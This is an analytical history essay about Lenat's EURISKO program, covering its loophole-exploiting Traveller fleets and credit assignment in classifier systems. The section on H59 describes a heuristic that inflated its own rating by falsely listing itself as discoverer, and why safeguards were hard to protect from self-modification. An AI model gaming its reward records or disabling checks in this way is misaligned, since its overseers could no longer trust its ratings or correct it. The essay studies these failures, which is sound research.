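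Sometimes fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different fleet next.

The surviving rules restricted later changes, so the search became less random as it went on. The first lessons were to use more ships, smaller ships and more armour. A more general lesson, which Lenat calls the "nearly extreme" heuristic, was to go close to a limit without reaching it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, and most had an agility slightly above the minimum.

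By the time of Lenat's 1983 paper, EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours on this work, presumably including the preparations for the second tournament. Johnson reports some 10,000 battles before the first tournament. Even at two minutes each, these would have taken 333 hours, and Lenat had created the EnergyGun unit only a month before the tournament. Most of the battles must have been short, unless he had many computers running at once. Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked, so the fleet was partly his own work.

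### The fleet of 1981

Traveller players have preserved a listing of the winning fleet. The roles in the table are partly guesses by Pete and other players, since the listing does not explain them.

| Class | Ships | Tons | Agility | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Main battle line, with heavy armour and missiles |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Perhaps an armed tanker |
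| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Unclear |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Hitting small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Perhaps the ship that nobody could hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Fighter |

collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, counts 86 ships on the table at the start and ten inside other ships. The ten are evidently the Wasps and Bees.

The listed prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the budget. The listing does not mention a discount, but one may explain the excess. Several sample craft in Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*, a collection of corrections to the ship-design rules, cost 20% less than the sum of their parts, and the same discount on every ship would bring the fleet down to 0.98 trillion.

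### Why 96 ships beat 20

Lenat gives the numbers for a typical tournament battle against a conventional fleet.

| | EURISKO's ships | Enemy ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After 1 exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After 2 exchanges | 70 | 11 |
| After 4 exchanges | 46 | 1 |

One more exchange finished off the enemy. EURISKO lost more ships than it sank in every one of these rows and still won easily.

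Pete explains this by Lanchester's law, a result from military mathematics. If every ship can shoot at every enemy ship, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because an extra ship adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more target. In the first exchange, 20 large ships sank 15, or 0.75 each, while 96 small ones sank five, or about 0.05 each. A large ship was about 14 times as effective as a small one. But EURISKO had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, so its advantage in numbers outweighed the enemy's advantage in effectiveness. At these rates, the enemy would have needed about 25 large ships for an even fight.

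The later rows are probably approximate, because they imply that eleven enemy ships sank 24 ships in two exchanges. That is more than one each per exchange, but Lenat describes most of them as sinking one.

The rules helped the smaller ships by allowing only one huge gun per ship. One shot from such a gun could destroy a ship, but twenty large ships could fire only twenty of these shots per exchange, and many were fired at cheap ships. A linear model could easily have missed the advantage of numbers, because the benefit grows with the square of the number of ships, not in proportion to it.

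### Useless weapons as armour

Most ships in the fleet carried a single laser among some 50 batteries, or groups of weapons that fire together. Lenat says the laser was there only to absorb damage. According to the Traveller Wiki errata, a hit on a ship's weapons removes one battery, however severe the hit, or weakens the battery if it is the last of its type. A player in the discussion by Munn and colleagues adds that the defender chose which system to lose. A ship could therefore give up a laser it did not need and keep firing its missiles. Another player had wondered why the same designs had so many "relatively useless energy weapons".

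### The ship that nobody could hit

EURISKO came across its strangest ship by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy's large ships could not hit it, though they fired at it round after round. EURISKO then made it a design rule to include one such ship in the fleet.

The tiny ship had no weapons and could not win a battle, but the rules let a player pull damaged ships out of the front line and repair them. A losing player could leave the tiny ship alone in front, repair the others behind it, and then in effect start the battle again, repeating this until they happened to be winning. A fleet with a tiny ship could not lose to an opponent that was unable to hit that ship.

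It is not certain which ship in the listing this was. Pete identifies it as the Wasp, but the fleet had seven Wasps, each with a weapon, whereas Lenat describes a single unarmed ship. The errata mention a related loophole. The rules had an emergency mode that gave a ship extra agility, and the original wording led to missile ships that stayed in it all the time, which the rule-writers had not intended.

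A very general rule in EURISKO set off a search for something that could destroy a tiny ship, in case an opponent had brought one too. The search produced a slow, moderately sized ship with no armour, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator gun. Players usually ignored this gun because its broad beam glances off heavy armour, but it is very easy to aim. Any normal warship would have destroyed the slow ship quickly, so it was worth buying only for use against the tiny ships that existed because of the repair rule. No other entrant had brought one, which left Lenat a little disappointed.

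### Crews counted in powers of ten

Lenat also describes a loophole in the casualty rule that EURISKO used in designing its ships. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. If a ship needed 99 people to operate, the first hit would cripple it with a crew of 99, because only 10 would be left, but a crew of 101 would drop to 100 and could still operate the ship.

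In the errata, the rule looks slightly different. The game recorded only the order of magnitude of a ship's crew, and a hit lowered it by one step, so a crew of 101 would drop to "10 to 99". That hit would be harmless only if the players read the range as 99. No ship in the 1981 listing has a crew of 101, so the design may belong to the 1982 fleet or to one that EURISKO tried and abandoned.

### Fuel tanks, tankers and fighters

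The 1981 fleet met the jump requirement with drop tanks, which are external fuel tanks that a ship can discard. By one player's account, the fuel for jump-3 takes up about 30% of a ship's internal space. That would be 3,330 tons for a Eurisko-class ship, which has only 555 tons of fuel inside. The drop tanks freed most of the space that the jump fuel would have filled.

One player in the discussion by Munn and colleagues points out that this would be a terrible flaw in a war, because an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw to a safe distance and wait about 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of fuel. But in the tournament, fleets didn't have to travel after a battle.

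Two further tricks came from a heuristic about making parts coincide. When two roles in a design could be filled by the same kind of thing, the heuristic was to study what happens if one thing fills both. In a companion paper, Lenat describes how this led to using warships as fuel tankers. The rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as tankers. If these were also warships, they could trade places with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly permitted this, but players had done it only in desperation near the end of a battle. The Garter class may be an example, since players have noted that it is heavily armed although its code suggests a tanker.

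The other trick combined a fighter with its carrier by giving each fighter just enough equipment to reach the battle by itself, which it then discarded. Lenat admits that EURISKO first found this more or less by accident and rated it lower than it deserved. In the published listing, the small craft travel inside larger ships, so it is unclear how this tactic fitted into the final fleet.

### Two victories and a set of new rules

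At the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, EURISKO's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The next opponents gave up in the first or second round of fire. Most of EURISKO's battles took a few minutes, while most battles at the tournament took two to four hours.

The last opponent also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, though his fleet was less extreme. Lenat told him what the tiny ship could do when combined with the repair rule. The opponent had no ship like it and nothing that could hit it, so he surrendered before the special ships had to fight. This was the only battle in which they mattered.

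At least one other entrant, the runner-up, had chosen slow, armoured ships, so people could find the main idea too, though most did not.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and the publisher's later corrections dealt with other loopholes of the same type.

| What the rules had allowed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Repairing damaged ships during a battle | Prohibited after 1981 |
| Tankers and damaged warships trading places at once | From 1982, the exchange took time |
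| Fighters that brought themselves to the battle | Illegal from 1982 |
| Meeting the jump requirement with drop tanks | An official correction bars such fleets |
| Crew losses in powers of ten | Later rules divide the crew into equal sections |
| Armed ships in permanent emergency agility | Later rules stop them from firing most weapons in that mode |

Tom R found the correction about drop tanks in a collection of errata, but not in his own copy of the tournament rules. Lenat expected a ban on drop tanks for July 1983.

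According to Johnson, the organisers published the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told him that a week would not have been enough in the first year. But EURISKO now had some general rules about the game that still applied. It soon used the "nearly extreme" heuristic to design a ship with massive firepower and practically no defence. Most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. Experienced players had jeered at the first fleet for lacking large weapons, and they jeered at the second for lacking armour as well. The second fleet won, and the last opponent again resigned without firing.

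Lenat writes that the 1982 changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink, so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. As an illustration, if a fleet were only as agile as its least agile ship, a hit that reduced one of 50 ships from an agility of 6 to 2 would lower the whole fleet to 2. Sinking that ship would leave 49 ships and restore the fleet's agility to 6.

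Traveller players doubt parts of this story. One says the written rules do not mention scuttling a ship, and Pete suspects that a referee allowed it on the day. He could not find a listing of the 1982 fleet, which might have shown what it was designed to do. Lenat's paper confirms that he saw self-sinking ships as a loophole in the new rules, but it does not describe a ship sinking itself at the tournament.

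EURISKO did not compete a third time. In his 1983 paper, Lenat was still looking forward to that year's tournament and its new rules. A year later, he told Johnson that the organisers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and would discontinue the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which Munn and colleagues quote, mentions the threat but not the request. The paper is compatible with these later accounts if the organisers approached Lenat after he had finished it. Johnson's account comes from Lenat, and Drexler's probably does too, so neither is the organisers' own.

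### Whose goal did the fleets miss?

Lenat called EURISKO's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and thought most of them had little application to real ships. He did not consider this a failure, because he had wanted to win the tournament, not to advance naval warfare. He had expected the unrealistic rules to help. Other players started from what works in real life and designed the kind of fleet the rule-writers had anticipated, while EURISKO had no common sense about warfare to hold it back. Lenat joked that the program might have "arrived" when it first failed to win.

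Lenat's measure of success was nearly the same as his goal. EURISKO selected fleets by how they performed in simulated battles, and those fleets also won in the tournaments. Unlike Barricelli and Fogel's group, Lenat had no reason to intervene, because the loopholes helped him win.

The rule-writers wanted victory to go to a fleet that made sense as a fleet, and their rules were a proxy for that. By their standard, a navy that cannot leave the battlefield, or that sinks its own ships to keep up its average speed, exploits the rules, even if it is a success for the person who enters it.

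Some parts of the 1981 fleet were more artificial than others. Superior numbers are an advantage in real battles too, and Pete considers the main battle line fair by both the letter and the spirit of the rules, but he considers the tiny ship "way over the line". The players in his discussion disagree about the drop tanks. One thinks that they violated the principle of the contest and that the organisers should never have admitted the fleet. Another replies that the squadron could make the required jump, that nothing obliged it to jump again, and that organisers who enforce unwritten principles will look biased.

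The second player has a point about tournaments, but tightening the written rules has limits. Players tried it in 1961 at Bell Labs with Darwin, a game in which programs hunted each other in a computer's memory. The rules let every program protect up to 20 instructions, which made Douglas McIlroy's 15-instruction program impossible for rivals to kill. The players then lowered the limit, which was enough to deal with a single known program. The Traveller organisers changed several rules out of more than a hundred pages, and each change could combine with the other rules in ways nobody had tested. EURISKO could then search the new rules for loopholes by simulating battles, as it had with the old ones.

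## How did a EURISKO heuristic raise its own rating?

H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, raised its own rating almost to the top of the scale by changing the records on which EURISKO based its ratings. Those records were less protected than the Traveller rules, which EURISKO could search for loopholes but could not rewrite.

Lenat describes this in one paragraph on page 90 of his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, the third in a series on the nature of heuristics. The heuristic H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999, or close to it, out of 1000. Lenat was excited but at first could not understand what it was doing so well. By monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 put its own name down as one of the discoverers.

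### How the credit reached H59

The paper gives no formula for rewarding discoverers, but the story implies a sequence like this:

1. A heuristic produces a conjecture, which EURISKO stores as a unit with a Worth.
2. The unit records the name of the heuristic that discovered it.
3. H59 responds to the high Worth of the new conjecture by adding "H59" to the record.
4. EURISKO raises the Worth of every heuristic that the record names, including H59.

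EURISKO used the names recorded with a conjecture as a proxy for which heuristics had done the work of discovering it. The proxy worked as long as only the discovering heuristic's name was recorded. But EURISKO did not check the names against what had happened when the conjecture arose, so a false entry earned credit just as a true one did. Lenat does not say which slot held the names. MyCreator is the obvious candidate, although "discoverers" suggests a slot that could hold several names.

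The numbers in this example are invented. Every heuristic starts with a Worth of 500. Each conjecture changes the Worth of its listed discoverers by a tenth of the difference between the conjecture's Worth and 500. One heuristic makes five conjectures. Another makes none, but lists itself as a discoverer of any conjecture with a Worth above 800.

| Worth of the conjecture | Change for each listed discoverer | Heuristic that made all five | Heuristic that only adds its name |
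|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | +40 | 540 | 540 |
| 200 | −30 | 510 | 540 |
| 850 | +35 | 545 | 575 |
| 300 | −20 | 525 | 575 |
| 950 | +45 | 570 | 620 |

The second heuristic ends with a higher Worth than the one that did the work, because it acts only after EURISKO has rated a conjecture and so never loses points for a bad one. It can also add its name to the work of several heuristics. If four heuristics each had the record in the table, each would have a Worth of 570, while the second heuristic, which only added its name, would have 980.

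EURISKO favoured heuristics with a short running time as well as a high Worth, which probably made this worse. Adding a name to a record takes very little time, so H59 would have had an advantage on both counts.

EURISKO checked its heuristics for some faults. For example, it could detect that a heuristic's quick test for relevance took longer than the careful test, and Lenat reports that this happened many times. But this check only compared running times, so it could not have revealed a false name.

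A later account on the discussion site LessWrong describes a heuristic that entered its name as the creator of other useful heuristics, whereas Lenat's paper refers to conjectures. The method is the same in both versions. People can now check whether the program's source code supports the story, because the code has survived, as White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*.

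### Why Lenat protected part of the code

Lenat investigated H59 because its Worth rating was so high. If H59 had added its name to only one good conjecture in ten, its rating might have been unremarkable, and he would have had less reason to look.

One possible repair would be a rule that a heuristic may add its name only to conjectures it has produced. But the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, which, as Lenat points out, would have included any safeguard he added. EURISKO was always changing its own parts, and one of these changes might disable the check by chance. H59 would then gain Worth again, and EURISKO would use it more.

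Lenat writes that this type of manipulation was particularly difficult to prevent, but he does not describe a heuristic that disabled a safeguard. EURISKO did, however, destroy the environment it was running in by overwriting data belonging to *atoms*, Lisp's indivisible items, such as names and numbers. It could do this once it had arrived at the concept of atoms while exploring the Lisp language. Lenat found this hard to prevent too. Write access and an unlucky change were enough to cause the damage, without any reward.

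Lenat's eventual solution for H59 was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He does not list what it contained. H59 changed the names that the procedure for awarding credit read, and apparently never changed the procedure itself, so protecting only the procedure would not have stopped it. The protected code would also have had to control which code could write those names, or check them against a record that heuristics could not edit.

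Even then, the protection would not correct a bad rating. If EURISKO overrated trivial conjectures that a heuristic had made, the heuristic's name would belong in the record, but it would still gain Worth it did not deserve.

Protecting part of the code also limits a program that is supposed to improve itself. Lenat had argued against separating ordinary heuristics from those that work on other heuristics, because EURISKO could apply the same methods to both. EURISKO cannot damage code that it isn't allowed to change, but it also cannot correct mistakes there, so a person has to.

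### The heuristic that called for its own deletion

Lenat describes a second bug as even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem.

How much EURISKO lost depended on when this heuristic deleted itself. If there had been 20 machine-made heuristics, deleted in random order, it would on average have deleted nine or ten others before itself. If it had deleted itself last, EURISKO would have lost everything it had learned about heuristics.

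Unlike H59, this heuristic did not gain any credit. It was a sweeping generalisation that EURISKO could act on immediately. Protecting the code that awards credit would not have helped, because deleting poor heuristics was a normal part of EURISKO's work.

### Rules that pay one another

*Classifier systems* show what can happen when rules have no access to the code that rates them. John Holland of the University of Michigan and Judith Reitman presented the first working one in 1978. A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action. When messages from the environment or other classifiers match its condition, it can post its own message. Some messages cause the system to act on the environment.

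Each classifier, or rule, has a rating called its *strength*. A genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution, can create new rules by recombining and mutating strong old ones. Strength therefore affects both how often the system uses a rule and what kinds of rules it will have later.

In a paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (Grefenstette, 1985), Holland explains how his *bucket brigade* algorithm, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire, calculates a rule's strength. Holland wanted to credit rules that act early and set up a later success, a problem he notes Samuel had already explored in his checkers program.

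When several classifiers match the current messages, they compete by bidding. The bid of classifier C at time t is

b(C, t) = c × r(C) × s(C, t)

Here s is the classifier's strength and r is its specificity, which is higher the more details its condition requires. The constant c is well below 1, for example 1/8. The highest bidders become active, and each one pays its bid out of its strength:

s(C, t+1) = s(C, t) − b(C, t)

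The payment goes to the classifiers whose messages activated C. If there were n of them, each one, here called C′, receives an equal share:

s(C′, t+1) = s(C′, t) + b(C, t)/n

On the next step, any classifiers that C's message activates pay C in the same way. When the environment provides a reward, called a payoff, all classifiers active at that moment share it equally. Holland compares a classifier to a middleman, who stays in business only by earning at least as much from customers as he pays to suppliers.

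### A chain of three rules

Suppose classifier A prepares the way for B, B prepares the way for C, and C's action earns a payoff of 50. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength. A responds directly to the environment, so its bid does not go to another classifier.

On the first run, A pays 10 and receives 10 from B. B receives 10 from C. C pays 10 and earns 50, which brings its strength to 140. C therefore bids 14 on the second run, and B profits by 4.

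| Run | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| After many runs | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The payoff takes three runs to affect A because each run passes the increase back by one classifier. Eventually all three classifiers approach a strength of 500, at which each gives up 50 and receives 50 on every run. The system credits A without keeping a history of which classifier did what.

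This is slow for long chains. Holland suggests adding a classifier that stays active throughout a whole activity, such as going home. It would share in the payoff at the end, and on the next run its higher strength would already benefit the classifiers at the beginning. But the rule for sharing payoffs does not depend on what an active classifier has done, so one that stayed active throughout and had no useful effect would receive the same share, much as useless instructions shared the credit in Friedberg's successful programs.

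### How a classifier can be paid for nothing

Holland considers a classifier that "parasitizes" another by sending the message the other needs without making the necessary change in the environment. He argues that the parasite will usually die out, because the second classifier also needs the environment to be in the right state. The second classifier therefore often fails to become active, and the parasite has paid its own bid without receiving anything.

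He sets aside what he calls a more interesting case, in which the parasite and the useful classifier are active at the same time. The formulas show what would happen if the chain above also had a classifier D that became active whenever A did. D would send B a suitable message but have no effect on the environment. A would still make the change that B needs, so B would become active every time and divide its payment between A and D.

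| Classifier | Contribution | Long-run strength without D | Long-run strength with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes the change B needs | 500 | 250 |
| B | Makes the change C needs | 500 | 500 |
| C | Earns the payoff | 500 | 500 |
| D | None | – | 250 |

D ends up with the same rating as A, and A's rating falls by half. This can harm the whole system. A's bid falls from 50 to 25, so a useless rival that bids 30 would now outbid it. Without A, neither the chain nor D would earn anything. Barricelli's parasites could similarly multiply until they destroyed the hosts they depended on.

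H59 tampered with the record by adding a false entry. An accurate log of which heuristic had produced each conjecture would have exposed it. D is free riding, and every entry in its case is correct. D did send a message that matched B's condition, and B gave D the amount of strength the formula required. D cannot write to its own strength, so protecting the code and the record would not prevent this.

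To find out that D is useless, someone would have to run the chain without it and see that the payoff stays the same. EURISKO made a similar comparison when it designed fleets to test competing explanations for a victory. Testing every classifier in a large system this way would take many extra runs, and the bucket brigade was attractive partly because it avoided them.

### Westerdale's counterexample

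In the same proceedings, Thomas Westerdale shows that credit can go to the wrong rule even when only one rule acts at a time. His example has three possible sequences of rules: h-b-c, d-b-e and d-f-g. Only rule e earns a payoff, which is 10. The first two sequences are equally likely.

When b acts, the next rule is e half of the time and c the other half, so b receives about 5 on average over many runs. It passes this back to the rule before it, which may be h or d. The table assumes that the three sequences are equally likely and that each rule passes on everything it receives.

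| First rule | Sequences it can start | Average payoff of those sequences | Average payment to the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h-b-c | 0 | 5 |
| d | d-b-e, d-f-g | 5 | 2.5 |

The only sequence that h can start never earns anything, yet h receives twice as much as d because b succeeds in a different sequence. As the ratings change, the system will choose h more often relative to d, which can lower the system's average payoff.

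Westerdale calls a scheme *safe* if the expected change in average payoff is never negative. He contrasts the bucket brigade with what he calls genetic schemes, which reward a rule only when the sequence it took part in succeeds that time. Those schemes would give h nothing. He shows that genetic schemes are safe and that this version of the bucket brigade is not.

This happens because b responds to two situations that it cannot distinguish but that have different consequences. In Westerdale's terms, b sets the subgoal of reaching any situation where b can act, and h achieves it. The subgoal is badly formulated because it includes a situation from which b cannot lead to a payoff.

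Westerdale was cautious about how far this result extends. He analysed a simpler scheme that left out Holland's bidding, which he considered much harder to analyse, and wondered whether this simplification made the bucket brigade look "rather silly". He also thought rewarding subgoals made intuitive sense, because it makes learning depend less on the luck of a single run. In 1989 he published *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* (Westerdale, 1989).

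His example also keeps the set of rules fixed, while Holland expected new rules to correct the mistakes of general ones. Suppose the system discovered a more specific version of b that responds only after d. This rule would always lead to e, so it would earn 10 and could outbid the original b. The original would then act only after h and earn nothing, and h's income would disappear. So the counterexample shows what can happen until the system finds such a rule, which might take a long time.

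### What went wrong in practice

Holland's parasite and Westerdale's sequences are theoretical, and neither paper reports an experiment in which they occurred. Researchers observed less specific failures in working classifier systems. They had trouble getting Holland's full system to behave as he had envisaged, even after many modifications, and interest declined. Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg published a critical review of the field in 1989. Two persistent difficulties were keeping long chains of rules together and keeping a general rule alongside its more specific exceptions. Grefenstette's *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988) addressed how to assign credit when many rules act in sequence. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) still judged that classifier systems had never succeeded in their goal.

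Free riding may not have caused these disappointments, since the slow movement of credit along a chain would hurt performance even if every rule were useful. Some experiments from the 1990s come closer to Westerdale's argument. They used a simplified classifier system designed by Wilson and required increasingly long sequences of actions before a reward. Rules that were too general, like Westerdale's b, interacted badly with the mechanism for producing new rules, and performance broke down completely.

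Wilson's later system, XCS (1995), deals with such rules by changing the measure. It selects rules for how accurately they predict their rewards, regardless of size. In Westerdale's example, b receives either 10 or 0, so a prediction of 5 is always wrong. Two narrower rules, one for each situation, could both predict perfectly, so XCS would tend to favour them over b, even though one of them predicts a reward of zero.

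Other researchers kept the idea of an economy but made its rules stricter. In the late 1980s, Jürgen Schmidhuber let rules set their own bids and required the system to conserve credit, so that payments could not create it. Eric Baum's *Hayek machine* added stronger property rights, under which one agent at a time owns the right to act and the next owner has to buy it. *Economy of Minds* generalises this design to agents built from a shared language model, each with its own bid and wealth.

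Under Baum's arrangement, D could not collect half of B's payment just by being active at the same time as A. D would have to buy the right to act from A and then sell it to B. D could profit only if B paid more than D had paid A, and B could prevent this by outbidding D and buying directly from A.

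## How reliable is the EURISKO record?

The story of H59 rests on one paragraph by Lenat, who wrote EURISKO. He is also the main source for the protected code, the results in mathematics and most of what happened at the tournaments. For forty years, other researchers could not check his account against the program because he did not release its code.

The 1981 victory is better supported than the rest of the record because it happened in public. Lenat cites a report in that year's *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a Traveller magazine, for the details of the win and a complete listing of the fleet. Pete places the listing in the tenth issue. Some 35 years after the tournaments, he found conflicting accounts of whether the tournaments had used rules beyond the published ones. His best guess was that the 1981 tournament had not and the 1982 tournament probably had. Without the 1982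 rules, nobody can check what Lenat wrote about the loopholes in them.

Johnson's 1984 article adds detail but isn't independent evidence, since Johnson got the story from Lenat. Later writers have changed it further. Some call EURISKO a world champion, though Lenat claimed only the top ranking in the United States. Johnson wrote that the 1982 rules were published late, but in the LessWrong article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the rules are changed one week before the contest, which sounds more like an ambush. In Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a Traveller enthusiast who tried to get the basic facts straight thought the story was drifting into legend.

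### Lenat's share of the win

Lenat was open about how much he had helped. He reviewed EURISKO's results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. The 1,300 hours of fleet work would have included more than a hundred reviews if they all ran on one workstation, but he sometimes ran several workstations at once, so the real number may be lower.

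Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them, while he spotted the significance of the rest. He said he also caught errors that EURISKO would eventually have corrected, but only after wasting a lot of time.

An invented example shows how this kind of help affects the result. Suppose EURISKO writes 20 design rules every night, four of them sound. Without help, it has 40 sound rules and 160 unsound ones after ten nights. If Lenat deletes three quarters of the unsound rules each morning, it has 40 of each. EURISKO still wrote every sound rule, but now half of its rules are sound instead of a fifth, and it spends far less time on bad designs.

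EURISKO could have "found" the winning designs and still have needed Lenat's help to do so in 1,300 hours, since he did part of the selection. His rewards also make the ratings harder to interpret. If he rewarded a heuristic by raising its Worth, which would have been the obvious method, then a high Worth partly reflected what he liked.

The selection by hand weakens the claim that EURISKO improved itself, although the victory was still real because the fleet won against actual opponents. Lenat's 60% is an estimate, and he reports no run in which he left the program alone for comparison. In another project, EURISKO evolved simulated animals, and Lenat reports that they hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided them. He gives no figures, and the comparison shows that heuristics helped, but not how EURISKO would have done without him.

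People also made some of the larger decisions. Lenat started the fleet work by pointing at the Games topic with a cursor. In the work on computer chips, James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided that EURISKO was designing devices at too low a level, and the team changed how it described them. But Gibbons also co-authored the 1982 paper on the chips, so an expert in the field vouched for those results, while nobody in a similar position did so for H59.

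### The dispute over AM

Researchers had already questioned how well Lenat's descriptions of his earlier program, AM, matched the program itself. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complain that much artificial intelligence research consists of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating what theory they contain, which gives other researchers little to build on. They use AM as an example of a program that performed impressively while its techniques remained obscure. They attribute the problem partly to the youth of the field, which had no clearly defined way of doing research.

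They worked through Lenat's thesis and found places where his description could not be quite right. Lenat answered them point by point in a draft from October 1982, and he conceded many of the details:

- The thesis lists 243 heuristics, but he had often coded several together as one large piece. Counted that way, AM had about 150.
- The rules for suggesting new tasks had no fixed place in the program. In the end he kept them in one long list, and AM ran all of them whenever the priority of its best task fell too low.
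- He had left some conditions out of the printed rules to avoid repeating the headings above them.

Lenat maintained that he had described AM's control procedure correctly and that only the rules lacked detail. That is a significant concession, because the control procedure just picked the next task, while the rules did the mathematics. A reader who wanted to know why AM reached prime numbers needed the actual rules. Lenat said he strongly agreed with the moral of the criticism but wished the critics had chosen someone else's program.

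Ritchie and Hanna also worried about how much Lenat had read into AM's results. The name "primes", for example, came from AM's user. A mathematician who sees that name thinks of centuries of theorems that AM did not contain.

Lenat and John Seely Brown published a reply in 1984, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. They attributed most of the discrepancies to miscommunication and considered the omitted heuristics the most serious discrepancy. Much of the reply concerns Lenat's 1983 point that AM did well because small changes to Lisp code happened to yield meaningful mathematics.

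The step that led AM towards numbers is a good example. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that

- both lists are empty, or
- their first elements match and the remaining parts of the lists pass the same test.

Deleting just "their first elements match" from the definition of list equality produces a test of whether two lists have the same length, which is the basis of counting. Deleting the condition on the remaining parts instead produces a test of whether the lists begin with the same element, which is less important but still makes sense. In a language where such edits usually produced nonsense, AM's heuristics would have had much less to choose from.

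This reply explains AM's success but also removes some of the credit AM seemed to deserve for it. If Lisp made good concepts common, it was easier than it seemed to find them using AM's ratings of interestingness. Lenat and Brown accepted that this raised the question of where the meaning of AM's concepts really lay.

Their explanation is plausible and fits AM's decline as its definitions grew longer, but they arrived at it after the fact. Lenat had admitted a similar problem in 1983, when he listed the conditions under which discovery programs do well and used them to explain AM and EURISKO. He called the argument circular because he had derived the conditions from those two programs, and said that only work in new fields could test them. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it showed interesting and novel behaviour, but a "methodological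 failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

Lenat's colleagues at Stanford reviewed EURISKO. The university's archives hold a three-page report from May 1983 by Barbara Hayes-Roth, *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (the catalogue's spelling), with Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors.

### How the code turned up

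Lenat later said that he had not kept a copy of either program. His refusal to share EURISKO made some people suspect that it had never worked as he described.

A joke in Lenat's thesis led to the discovery of the code. After naming the files that made up AM, he had written, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" On 24 November 2023, the programmer White_Flame was discussing how odd this invitation looked beside Lenat's later secrecy. "AM" is almost impossible to search for, but the file names were unusual, and searching for them led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Lenat's old files were all there, including AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. Earlier searches had missed them because they were behind a password until his death that August.

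At first nobody knew whether the code would run, because Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that Lenat had used, was obsolete. Some of its original developers had been reviving it since 2020. *The Medley Interlisp Project*, by Young, Masinter and colleagues, describes how the team spent a year fitting together fragments from at least three slightly different versions before they had one that worked. A programmer called seveno4 then ran EURISKO on the revived system, reportedly with almost no changes, and published the source code with instructions.

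This shows that EURISKO existed, which some had doubted. It is much less clear how closely the surviving files match the programs in Lenat's papers. White_Flame dates the AM files to about 1977, after the thesis, and white-flame warns in the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of them is much newer than the others. Someone had also split another file in two after Lenat wrote the thesis. Older versions remain in the archive, and a faithful reconstruction might need them.

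The EURISKO instructions explain how to compile and start the program, but they do not date the version or mention H59, the protected code or Traveller. White_Flame found that the Traveller files were mixed in with the others and still needed sorting. In 2024, Traveller players heard that the people working on the code planned to release this material later.

Even a complete copy of the code might not contain H59. EURISKO created and changed heuristics as it ran, so whatever it learned would survive only if Lenat saved it. The fleet work also ran on Xerox workstations, and the copies in the Stanford archive may come from a different stage of the project. A new run would not repeat the old one, because EURISKO made some choices at random and Lenat's morning edits were not part of the program.

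Interlisp has changed too. Lenat reports that EURISKO once sped up Lisp's EQUAL function by placing the faster EQ test in front of it. This worked only because Interlisp had a small bug, which somebody fixed immediately. EURISKO could not make the same discovery on a repaired system.

### A log from March 1981

Lenat's files include a log of a EURISKO run from 29 March 1981, about two months before he created the EnergyGun unit. The program first collects examples of familiar concepts, including 200 examples of odd numbers and 78 of primes. It then takes H1, a heuristic for making specialised versions of things that sometimes work well, and applies it to H1 itself. This produces five altered copies, named H1-1 to H1-5.

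The log confirms that EURISKO rewrote its own heuristics in the way Lenat described. It also shows that many of the changes were trivial. In a copy of one heuristic, EURISKO replaced 13 with 5 in a command that printed a message. In a copy of another, it jumbled the words of the short description. EURISKO detected that this second copy did nothing new and marked it for destruction.

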